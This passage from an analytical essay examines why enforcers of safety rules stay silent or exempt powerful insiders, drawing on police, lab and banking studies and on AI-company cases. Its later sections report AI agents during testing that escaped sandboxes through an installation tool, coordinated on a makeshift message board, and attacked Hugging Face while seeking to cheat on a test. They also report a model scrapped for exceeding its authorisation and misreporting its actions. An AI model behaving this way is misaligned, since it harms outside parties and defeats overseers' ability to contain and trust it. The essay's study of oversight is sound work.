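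Both results could be right. The London officers belonged to standing groups and had time to learn what their colleagues and supervisors would tolerate, while the Dallas pairs might spend only an hour together. Research teams at AI companies are more like the London groups. However, both studies count only misconduct that somebody alleged or punished. A unit with a perfect code of silence would have no recorded misconduct, so these data can't show how far silence spreads.

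### Why honest members may want a code

Benoit and Dubra (2004), in *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?*, offered an explanation of why honest officers, and not only corrupt ones, would want a code of silence. Their explanation involves neither fear nor affection. As Muehlheusser and Roider describe the model, officers range from those who behave very badly to those whose lapses are minor. A union represents them all, and it can either tell the court everything it knows about an accused officer or defend every officer regardless. The court knows which policy the union follows, but it makes mistakes, so it may take a fairly good officer for a bad one.

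To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 officers are accused, 900 of them innocent and 100 guilty. The court convicts anyone it considers more likely guilty than not. The union's information about each case is wrong 5% of the time.

If the union is candid, it speaks against 95 of the guilty officers and, by mistake, 45 of the innocent ones. The court convicts all 140 because 68% of them are guilty. An innocent officer therefore has a 5% chance of conviction.

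If the union defends everyone, its statements carry no information, so the court ignores them. The court relies on its initial belief that an accused officer has a 10% chance of being guilty, and it acquits all 1,000. An innocent officer's risk of conviction drops from 5% to zero. If officers care only about their own conviction, innocent and guilty officers both prefer the blanket defence. The public is worse off because 100 guilty officers go back to work.

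The blanket defence works by keeping the court ignorant while the court still thinks well of the police, not by persuading anyone. London Business School's *What 'the blue wall of silence' means for police reform*, an account of a later lecture by Benoit, reports that investigators have learned to expect the wall of silence and often disregard officers' testimony in a colleague's favour.

The result reverses if the court starts out suspicious. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 officers are guilty. If the union tells the court nothing, the court convicts everyone, including the 400 innocent officers. A candid union would speak against only 20 of those 400, and the court would acquit the other 380, so honest officers have a strong interest in candour. The model predicts that a group's honest members will support silence when outsiders trust the group and oppose silence when that trust collapses.

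The model also suggests that better investigations would weaken the code. If the union's information were never wrong, reporting it truthfully would not endanger any innocent officer, and honest officers would gain nothing from silence.

Benoit and Dubra explain why a majority might favour a policy of silence. In their model, that majority is enough to produce complete silence, but this doesn't explain why an individual officer who has just watched a beating would go along with it. Muehlheusser and Roider model that individual's choice. In their model, a potential "black sheep" and an honest colleague play the same game twice, working either as a team or separately. Both benefit from forming a team, but the black sheep can then misbehave, and the colleague can report him. Honest people differ in how willing they are to report, and nobody can see this in advance. Reporting therefore reveals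 the colleague's willingness to report, and the black sheep, or anyone else who hears of it, may refuse to work with her in the second round. She keeps quiet to protect future cooperation, and the black sheep misbehaves because he expects her to.

Silence holds most reliably in lopsided teams, where the honest member needs the team badly and the black sheep could easily do without it. The chance to misbehave is then part of what keeps the black sheep on the team. Where both gain a lot from working together, silence depends on questionable assumptions about what each would infer from the other's unexpected moves. When Muehlheusser and Roider rule out those assumptions, the silence disappears from their model and the black sheep behaves.

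Survey evidence supports the idea that people worry about their standing. Muehlheusser and Roider cite a survey of 3,400 Toronto high school students in which 55% gave the stigma of being called an informer as a reason for not reporting. For every type of misbehaviour, the students mentioned concerns about reputation more often than the threat of revenge. Adults can also lose chances at promotion. Richard Krupp, who reported misconduct in California's prison system, stopped applying for promotions after he went to interviews and found defendants from his own whistleblowing case on the panel.

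### Punishing people who can strike back

Economists have used public-goods games to test how people behave when they risk revenge for punishing a rule-breaker, which surveys and models don't settle. In these games, each player does best by keeping their money, but the group does best if everyone contributes.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, ran such a game with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Each player in a group of four received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each player, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor got back only 0.4. Players then saw the others' contributions and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher one unit, and heavy punishment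 cost much more.

In earlier experiments, which ended after the punishment stage, punishment made people contribute more. Nikiforakis added a third stage, in which punished players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish them back. The game ran for ten rounds.

In the sessions where the groups changed every round, players contributed an average of 1.8 units in the last round when nobody could punish, and 3.1 when they could punish and strike back. In a comparison session where players could punish but not strike back, the average was 9.3, up from 2.8 when the same students could not punish. So the chance to retaliate removed most of the gain from punishment. The samples were small, with 36 people in the main sessions and 12 in the comparison. The paper also reports a 5% rise in contributions over all rounds, but its session averages imply a rise of about 40%. Even so, contributions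 were about half of those in the comparison session.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) concluded that when players could retaliate against punishment, cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Players retaliated against only about a quarter of punishments, so an enforcement system can fail even when most people who enforce the rules come to no harm. In a company, a low count of retaliation may mean either that staff are safe or that they have stopped enforcing the rules.

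In a later experiment, Engelmann and Nikiforakis placed few limits on who could punish whom, or when. Punishment raised earnings when nobody could avenge it, but when revenge was possible, they found no evidence that groups' earnings grew over time compared with groups without punishment.

The game is harsher than most workplaces because the players had no explicit way to coordinate and, in the 2004 design, nobody could defend a person who had suffered retaliation. A company can let its employees do both. But the players were students who risked part of an average payment of £17.90, while a tester at an AI company may be risking her career.

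### A rule for deciding whether to report

A simple inequality brings these pieces together. A person who cares about the outcome, but also about herself, should report if

pB > C + qL

Here p is the chance that her report changes the outcome, and B is how much that change is worth to her. C is the effort of reporting, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is what she would lose from it. All the values are on her own scale, so B can include the safety of strangers if she cares about them.

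Suppose a tester learns that a research team skipped a required test. She values getting the test run at 100 points. She thinks reporting the team would take effort worth 5 points, with a 30% chance of getting the test run and a 20% chance of provoking retaliation that would set her back 200 points. The expected benefit is 30 points and the expected loss is 5 + 40 = 45, so she stays silent, even though she thinks she would probably escape retaliation. Reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 12.5%.

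The police findings fit into this inequality. Officers in Agency 23 expected weaker discipline, which lowers the benefit of reporting, and a cold shoulder from colleagues increases the harm to the reporter. Honest doubt about a colleague's guilt makes B smaller, because stopping an innocent person has no benefit. The rule leaves out loyalty, which also discourages reporting because the reporter cares what happens to the colleague.

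An internal enforcer also takes a risk by staying silent. If the skipped test comes to light and her managers ask why she missed it, she could lose her job. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this and she would also lose 200 points if it happened. Reporting then avoids an expected loss of 20 points, which raises its benefit to 50, so she reports. A duty to report can therefore keep people from staying silent out of caution, but only if the company checks whether they carry it out.

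Reporting together changes every term in the calculation. Four testers who sign one report are harder to ignore, they share the work, and the company can't easily dismiss all four without stopping its own testing. Colleagues can't completely isolate them, since they have each other. Suppose the chance of success rises to 60%, the effort falls to 3 points, the chance of retaliation falls to 5%, and the loss if it happens falls to 150 points. The expected benefit is then 60 points, while the effort and expected loss total 10.5.

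But each tester has to decide before she knows what the other three will do. If they back out and she reports alone, she is 15 points worse off than if she had kept quiet. If they follow through, she gains 49.5 points. She should join if she thinks they are more than 23% likely to follow through. If each tester underestimates the others' willingness, as the officers surveyed by Klockars and colleagues may have done, four people who would all gladly sign may never learn that the others would too.

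She may also hold back because she is too confident in the others. If three colleagues are going to report anyway, with a 55% chance of success, her signature raises that chance by only five percentage points. She would gain 5 points by signing and lose 10.5, so she leaves it to them, and if all four reason this way, nobody reports.

| Invented case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
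| She would report alone | 30 | 45 | Silence |
| She would report alone, but silence could cost her job | 50 | 45 | Report |
| Three colleagues will report only if she does | 60 | 10.5 | Report |
| Three colleagues will report whatever she does | 5 | 10.5 | Silence |

If all four agree that nobody's name goes forward until everyone has signed, none of them can end up alone or leave the job to the others.

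### How far this carries over to AI companies

Police officers rely on each other for physical safety, and Muehlheusser and Roider note evidence that officers who report colleagues do not always get full backup in dangerous situations. A tester whose colleagues shun her faces no comparable physical danger. Unions, which adopt the blanket defence in Benoit and Dubra's model, also play little part at AI companies.

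Some ties between colleagues may be stronger in AI companies than in the police. AI researchers in the San Francisco area often share friends with their colleagues, and some live with them, so a tester who falls out with her team can lose much of her social life. The people she might ask for her next job may belong to the same circle. Colleagues who own shares may also lose money if her report delays a release, whereas a police officer's colleagues don't lose money when he reports a bribe.

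The kind of misconduct also differs between police and AI companies. In all but one of the cases that Klockars and colleagues used, the officer acted for personal gain. A researcher who skips a safety test usually wants to finish the work, which colleagues will find easier to excuse. The closest comparison may be officers who bend rules to get results. In the survey by Weisburd and colleagues, 43% of officers agreed that always following the rules is not compatible with getting the job done. Silence about skipped tests could therefore be more common than silence about theft, even among people with high standards.

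Muehlheusser and Roider's lopsided team resembles a common situation at AI companies. A star researcher can move to a competitor within weeks, while the tester who checks the researcher's work needs the team's help to run her tests. In the model, silence is most likely in teams like this. A tester with good job offers is in a stronger position, and many testers may have them because the field is so short of experienced people.

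Inside a company, the group that investigates an incident could play the part of the court in Benoit and Dubra's argument. If managers generally think well of their engineers, and an investigation could easily blame the wrong person, careful engineers have a selfish reason to hope that nobody tells the investigators much.

There is little direct evidence from AI companies, and some of it points against a code of silence. Colleagues of the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam once gave him a trophy for arguing for safety, which rewarded dissent in view of other staff. But this is only one case, and arguing for safety in general threatens colleagues less than reporting that one of them skipped a test.

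In July 2026, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter called this "pacing", meaning slowing down so that safety work can catch up. It came after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The signatories were asking their own employers to do something expensive, so AI staff are not generally afraid to speak.

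The letter still fits the decision rule quite well. With a thousand signatures, a company was unlikely to punish any particular signer. The letter asked for a change of policy, so signing it did not mean accusing a coworker. Large numbers can also put pressure on dissenters. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive, and a colleague who refused would have stood out.

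Klockars and colleagues designed their survey partly for police chiefs, and an AI company could adapt it fairly cheaply. The company would describe invented breaches to staff, such as a falsified test result or an unapproved copy of a model, and ask how serious each one is and whether they and their colleagues would report it. Because the breaches are invented, nobody would have to confess to anything. A gap between how serious staff consider a breach and how willing they are to report it would be a warning sign, particularly if it appeared only in some teams.

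In the decision rule, the chance of retaliation is the potential reporter's own estimate. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026, and the three warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that they had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and an internal memo from a research leader stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Neither account shows what the remaining staff concluded, but any who accepted the dismissed employees' account would have become more reluctant to report, even if OpenAI's explanation was true.

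## Informal exemptions for powerful insiders

An informal exemption is an unwritten practice of not applying a rule to particular people or projects. Knowing that a rule doesn't apply to certain people can be enough to stop an enforcer from applying it to them, even if no colleague threatens her. Suppose an AI company requires a security review before anyone copies an unreleased model to a new computing cluster. The chief scientist's team copies models without a review, and the security staff have learned not to ask, although nobody ever decided that the team was exempt.

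A recorded waiver could permit the same copying, but someone with the authority to grant it has to sign it and give a reason, and usually sets a limit, such as one model for two weeks. Other teams can then ask for the same terms, and an investigator can later find out who accepted the risk.

Many rules also leave room for judgement. If a rule requires a review "in proportion to the risk", an enforcer may approve a small, old model in five minutes and spend a week on a new one. This is legitimate if her reason concerns the model and not the person asking. One check is whether she would refuse the same request from a recent hire, in which case she is deferring to rank.

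If all 40 teams at the company copy models without a review, the chief scientist's team has no special privilege, because nobody follows the rule. The danger then is that a manager enforces it only against someone inconvenient, like the tester in the earlier example who kept logs on her laptop. If 38 teams comply and the chief scientist's does not, that team's treatment looks much more like an exemption. Outsiders can rarely get these numbers. Companies also keep waivers confidential, so someone who hears that a famous researcher skipped a review usually can't tell whether anyone approved it.

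### How one exemption undermines the next decision

An informal exemption causes the enforcer the most trouble when she has to apply the rule to someone else. Suppose she stops the head of robotics from copying a model without a review, and he points out that the chief scientist does it every month. If the chief scientist had a waiver, the enforcer could show it to the head of robotics. But she can't cite an unwritten practice, and she may not even be free to admit that it exists.

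She could insist that the chief scientist comply too, but she would need support from the managers who have tolerated his noncompliance. If she lets the head of robotics off, two teams are exempt. If she enforces the rule against him alone, he will reasonably wonder whether she is singling him out for personal reasons. Unequal punishment for the same breach is one of the better signs of pretext, and in this case she is the one who looks suspect. A manager who wants to remove her can now truthfully write that she applies the rules inconsistently.

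How far the damage spreads can depend on very small differences between people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot, and his argument also applies to rules. Suppose ten research leads, including the chief scientist, must get security reviews. Of the other nine, one will demand an exemption as soon as one colleague has it, another as soon as two colleagues have it, and so on up to nine. While nobody is exempt, all ten comply. If the company exempts the chief scientist and then grants every demand, each exemption prompts another demand until nobody is following the rule.

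Now suppose that the most sensitive lead would demand an exemption only after two colleagues had one, and that everyone else is the same as before. The chief scientist's exemption then remains the only one. A company that has granted one exemption without prompting further demands therefore knows little about what would happen if it granted a second.

Powerful people can become exempt from a safety rule without anyone ordering it, because an enforcer may work out that reporting them would leave her worse off. The tester in the previous section's decision rule expected to be 15 points worse off if she reported a skipped test alone. If the chief scientist runs the team, her chance of success might fall from 30% to 10% and the chance of retaliation might rise from 20% to 40%, leaving her 75 points worse off.

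### Idiosyncrasy credit

Groups often tolerate behaviour from valued members that they would punish in others. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) offered an explanation that psychologists still use. In this theory, each group member has a balance of "idiosyncrasy credit", made up of the others' good impressions of them. The balance determines how far the member can depart from the group's expectations before being punished.

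People earn credit mainly by being good at what the group does. Qualities unrelated to the task, such as high status elsewhere, also count. Recent deviations use up credit, and when none is left, the group no longer regards the person as a member. Newcomers can therefore gain the freedom to be unusual later by first conforming and doing good work, but may never get it if they are unusual from the start.

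Hollander added in a footnote that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation. So a star has more credit and also loses less of it with each breach. He gave no formula, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose a researcher who skips a safety review loses 1,000 points divided by her current balance. A newcomer with 25 points would lose 40, so her first skipped review would use up all her credit. A star with 100 points would lose 10 for her first, then 11, 13, 15, 20 and 32, so she could skip six reviews before running out, with only four times the newcomer's credit.

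If the star also earns 10 points from a successful project between one skipped review and the next, she never runs out of points. If the successes stopped, she would run out suddenly, because each skipped review takes away more points than the one before.

Hollander argued that leaders can ignore expectations that apply to members in general but lose credit quickly if they violate expectations attached to their own role. A research director may lose little credit for ignoring the rules on expenses. She may lose more for skipping a safety test if her staff think safety is part of a research director's job, rather than just paperwork. A company might therefore weaken these exemptions by making safety an explicit duty of its most senior researchers, so that a breach counts as doing the job badly.

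People who enforce safety rules also need standing with their colleagues, because objecting on Thursday to a model the group expects to ship on Friday goes against the group's norms. A safety specialist hired last month has had little time to earn that standing.

The paper was theoretical, and Hollander acknowledged that a single balance of credit held by a whole group is only an approximation. At an AI company, a star employee may have plenty of credit with researchers and none with the security team.

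More recent survey research supports part of the theory. In 2017, Matthew Quade, Rebecca Greenbaum and Oleg Petrenko published three studies, with more than a thousand participants in total, under the title *"I Don't Want to Be Near You, Unless…"*. Employees who behaved unethically had more conflict with coworkers and were ostracised more, but the link was weaker for high performers. The surveys can't rule out other explanations, such as high performers being better at hiding what they do, or people describing a successful colleague's behaviour more kindly. The studies also measured ostracism rather than formal discipline. Still, if coworkers are less likely to shun an unethical high performer, an enforcer who acts against one will probably have fewer allies.

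### Stars in scientific research

Universities offer better evidence on powerful insiders than companies do, because research misconduct cases more often become public. They also resemble AI companies in that a few scientists bring in much of the money and prestige, and the institution has to judge people it depends on.

The best-known recent case involves the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. The Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, hired him in 2010, when he was becoming famous for windpipe transplants. In 2011 and 2012, at the university's partner hospital, he gave three patients plastic windpipes seeded with their own stem cells. All three later died. An inquiry led by Sten Heckscher, a former senior judge, found that the university had hired Macchiarini despite bad references. The university also kept extending his contract after the hospital had ended his employment.

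Swedish law requires an ethics board to approve research on patients, but no board approved Macchiarini's operations. He defended them as emergency treatment, not research, although he published them as scientific advances. People in charge can exempt someone from a rule without openly setting it aside if they accept a description of the work that puts it outside the rule.

Four doctors at the hospital compared his articles with the patients' records and reported in 2014 that the articles made the results look much better than they were. The doctors said hospital managers threatened their jobs and accused them of reading the records without permission. The accusation had some basis, since Swedish law restricts who may open a patient's records, but the doctors could hardly have proved their case without the records.

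The university asked an outside surgeon, Bengt Gerdin, to investigate. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. Macchiarini submitted a rebuttal, and in August the university's head, Anders Hamsten, overruled Gerdin and cleared him. The university changed its position only after a Swedish television documentary aired in January 2016. Hamsten resigned within weeks, the university dismissed Macchiarini in March, and the government replaced the university's board later that year. In 2023 an appeals court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on the three patients.

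In 2018 the university's new president found Macchiarini and several co-authors guilty of misconduct, and put part of the blame on the doctors who had reported him, because they had co-authored some of the papers. This is defensible, since reporting a fraud should not excuse someone's own part in it. But the people who know most about a star's misconduct have often worked with the star, so a rule like this discourages the best-placed witnesses from coming forward.

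Karolinska had a conflict of interest even if everyone there was honest. Suppose a university would lose $20 million in grants if it found a star professor guilty. Clearing the professor would cost nothing unless the truth came out later, in which case the scandal would cost $100 million. If the university thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%, it saves money by clearing the professor, however sure it is of the professor's guilt. For a junior researcher who brings in $1 million and whose scandal would cost $10 million, the university saves money with a guilty verdict whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. Few administrators would reason this coldly, but the financial pressure would still make them more receptive to a star's rebuttal.

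In the United States, universities normally investigate their own researchers first, and a federal office then reviews the result if the case involves federal health funding. In 2020, Sweden moved judgements on serious misconduct from universities to a national board, but people who report a star researcher still work at the same university.

In 1995, the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, conducted a survey for the US Office of Research Integrity of people who had reported scientific misconduct. About two-thirds said they had faced at least one bad consequence, such as pressure to drop the allegation, counter-accusations or ostracism. About a quarter said they had faced something more serious, such as losing their position or being denied tenure, a promotion or a raise. Most said they would report misconduct again.

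This sample is better in one respect than the lists of famous whistleblowers discussed earlier, because the names came from official case files rather than the news. But it had fewer than a hundred respondents, who described their own treatment, and it left out anyone whose university settled the matter before the federal office heard of it. The gap between the two figures matters for AI companies because, if most retaliation consists of pressure and isolation, a count of dismissals will leave most of it out.

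There is good evidence that eminence stops protecting scientists at some point. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, 2017) compares citations to the earlier, unretracted papers of US biomedical scientists who had a paper retracted with citations to the work of similar scientists who had no retraction. On average, citations to the earlier work fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but the study found no such difference for honest mistakes.

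The economists' explanation is that colleagues thought highly of an eminent scientist's work, so news of fraud changes their opinion more. This also fits Hollander's remark about roles fairly well, since people expect a leading scientist to be honest.

These findings are consistent with the Macchiarini case. Azoulay and colleagues could study only people whose papers had been retracted, and Macchiarini's status helped him before that point, while the university was deciding whether anything was wrong. Harsh penalties may even make that earlier stage worse, because a star and the university will fight harder to prevent a guilty verdict when they have more to lose from it. The selection of cases could also explain some of the result. If universities find stars guilty only when the evidence is overwhelming, the stars in the sample will have done worse things than the others.

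Citations also measure only one kind of loss, and the losses can fall on the wrong people. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues, 2019) found that when a team's paper was retracted, eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent co-authors lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Readers seem to have blamed the junior people. The same could happen when a test goes wrong on a large AI project with a famous leader and many little-known engineers.

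### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft at first denied this but withdrew the denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked further questions. OpenAI told The New York Times, which broke the story, that it was proud of its record of building capable and safe systems.

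The test and the missing approval are both established, but it is less clear that anyone had exempted Microsoft. Its staff might have thought that a small trial did not count as a release, or one team might have ignored the procedure without telling anyone. The reaction to the breach is better evidence of an exemption than the breach itself. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway, after a long board meeting with Altman where nobody had mentioned it. If senior people knew about the test and did nothing, they had in effect exempted the company's most important partner from the safety board's rule.

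Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI to list every case in which a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures, and to explain when this would be allowed. The second request is sensible for any company, because a written answer would turn whatever exemptions exist into waivers that staff could cite or challenge.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Altman was also the target of the most famous attempt to discipline a powerful insider at an AI company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove him, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

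Some of the directors' complaints concerned safety procedures. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, in 2023 that the legal department had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the joint safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. If this account is right, it shows how easily a chief executive can create an exemption by telling a subordinate that someone else has already approved one, although an outsider could not distinguish this from a misunderstanding.

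Ilya Sutskever, another of the four directors and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, testified about his part in Altman's removal in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and sent it to the independent directors at their request. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever said he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved, a serious weakness in a document that helped remove a chief executive.

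OpenAI's reply relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

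The review is evidence that the crisis was not simply a fight over safety. But OpenAI published only the summary, and the firm reported to a committee of directors who had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Those directors had good reasons to hope for a result that kept the company together. This is a weaker version of Karolinska's problem, since an outside firm did the work.

The staff petition shows how much support Altman had. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk.

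None of this proves the staff were wrong. The board told them almost nothing about its reasons, and people who respect their chief executive will not abandon him over one unexplained phrase. The directors may have hoped their formal authority would be enough. In Hollander's terms, they tried to punish the member with the most credit without telling the group what he had done.

The episode affects enforcers regardless of who was right. OpenAI's staff saw directors lose their seats after using their formal power to dismiss the chief executive. A tester who reports to him would have little reason to expect a better result from enforcing a safety rule against him.

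### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Exemptions can also cover a project. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through a tool for installing software, swapped notes on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

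OpenAI already had automated monitors that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

At least two employees had raised the problem months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which they told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a summary of the Times report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says that according to the employees, the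 company added no safeguards in response. The summary also includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

More warning signs followed in late May, when an internal team noticed that agents were posting messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June but the tests went on. In early July the agents' activity crashed the installation tool. The tests resumed after the security team closed one route of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the tool. OpenAI says the leaders who handled this incident did not know about the message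 board the other team had seen in May. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring | Executives want them to go faster |
| Late May | A team sees agents posting messages and reaching the internet | They continue |
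| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | They continue |
| 4–5 July | The installation tool crashes and security staff open an incident | They resume after repairs |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI begins to stop them |

Whether this was an informal exemption depends on what OpenAI's rules required at the time. The company says it ran the tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do, and that it "now" requires monitoring for all tests of this kind, which suggests that no earlier rule required it. If so, the executives turned down a request for a stricter rule, which was a bad decision but not an exemption. The confusion in July also looks more like poor communication than deference to a favoured project.

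Other evidence points towards an exemption. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that the models may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy called for pausing their development. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Altman in September to ask how OpenAI had classified the models under that policy, who had classified them and when. He also asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, which he said OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied. If the reports are true and a rule required the monitoring, someone exempted those tests from the rule.

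An OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, according to a letter to Altman from Blumenthal (2026), a US senator. The remark suggests that staff had grown used to such events. If a breach happens often and nothing is done about it, staff stop treating it as a breach, and an enforcer who halts a test over it seems to be overreacting. Still, the remark comes from one anonymous person, and "related incidents" could include trivial ones.

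The warnings were slow to reach outsiders. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the employees' emails. In October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked about that omission and about OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach, but OpenAI gave them data on only part of it. Blumenthal complained that this limited what an independent audit could find.

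OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, a favoured project is exempt only if someone decides to let it continue, whereas before it could continue because nobody stopped it. An investigator can now ask who made that decision.

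### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did stop an important product two months after the breach. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but scrapped the release in late September after its researchers raised concerns (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said publicly that the model fell short of the company's standards. It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

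This is the strongest evidence from an AI company against the idea that commercially important projects are always exempt. A flagship model is among a company's most powerful projects, and delaying it costs money and gives competitors time. The safety staff's results still decided the matter, or at least the company was willing to say so. Jain's public role probably helps other enforcers at OpenAI, because they can now point to a case where the company rejected a model for failing their tests.

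The circumstances made it unusually easy to hold the model back, though. Congress was asking questions, and the failed tests concerned the same kind of behaviour that had just embarrassed the company. Another breach after the model's release would have been disastrous. Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra after disclosing that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models, as Blumenthal pointed out in his letter. So a known weakness did not always stop a release, even after July. The decision also did OpenAI limited harm, since the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

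It is also hard to tell how much resistance the safety staff had to overcome. If the executives agreed as soon as they read the results, they showed good judgement, but the case reveals little about what happens when an enforcer and a chief executive disagree. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's leadership still has the formal power to overrule its safety advisers, so the same executives could let the next model with poor results go ahead.

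## What enforcing costs compliance officers

Banks have employed internal enforcers for decades. When a bank fails or suffers a huge loss, investigators often publish what those enforcers said beforehand and how their bosses responded, but there is no comparable record for AI companies.

A compliance officer checks that a company's staff follow the law and the company's own rules. A risk manager limits how much the company could lose, for example by capping its exposure to any one client. The company pays both to restrain the people who earn its money. An AI tester who can delay a release is in much the same position, so these jobs are the closest comparison outside the AI industry.

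Successful restraint is also hard to see. Suppose a client pays a bank $20 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so a risk manager who drives the client away saves the bank an expected $30 million a year. But there is a 90% chance that the client would have caused no loss over the next ten years, in which case her colleagues would remember only the $200 million in fees she cost them.

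### What compliance officers say about the job

*Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño and colleagues, 2014) found that most ethics and compliance officers got their posts because their employers needed to answer outside critics. Inside the company, they faced serious doubts about whether their role was legitimate. The team interviewed 40 officers, according to the University of Kansas School of Business' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017). Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, said that business leaders tend to assume they "don't hire crooks" and so see little to worry about.

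In *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, the same researchers (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues) later described a "dual threat", in which colleagues see the officer as threatening and the officer feels threatened in return. Interviews like these are useful for showing how the friction arises, but interviews with 40 people can't show how common it is.

Most of the survey data is about stress. In late 2011, two American professional associations polled their members and received more than 970 replies. The Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics' *"Stress" Taking a Heavy Toll on Compliance and Ethics Professionals* (2012) reported that 60% had considered leaving their job in the previous 12 months, and 58% often woke at night worrying about work. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2022), 58% also described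 themselves as isolated or in an adversarial relationship.

Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publisher, ran a survey with an independent analyst in 2021. More than half of the 240 compliance officers who completed it said they were burned out. A later edition, CCI Media Group's *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2025), included anyone who identified themselves as working in compliance and did not collect job titles.

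Another trade publication, Compliance Week (2023), received 322 replies to its annual survey and described compliance officers as "overwhelmingly happy in their jobs". But in each of the four previous years, a lack of support and resources was the worry that most often kept them awake.

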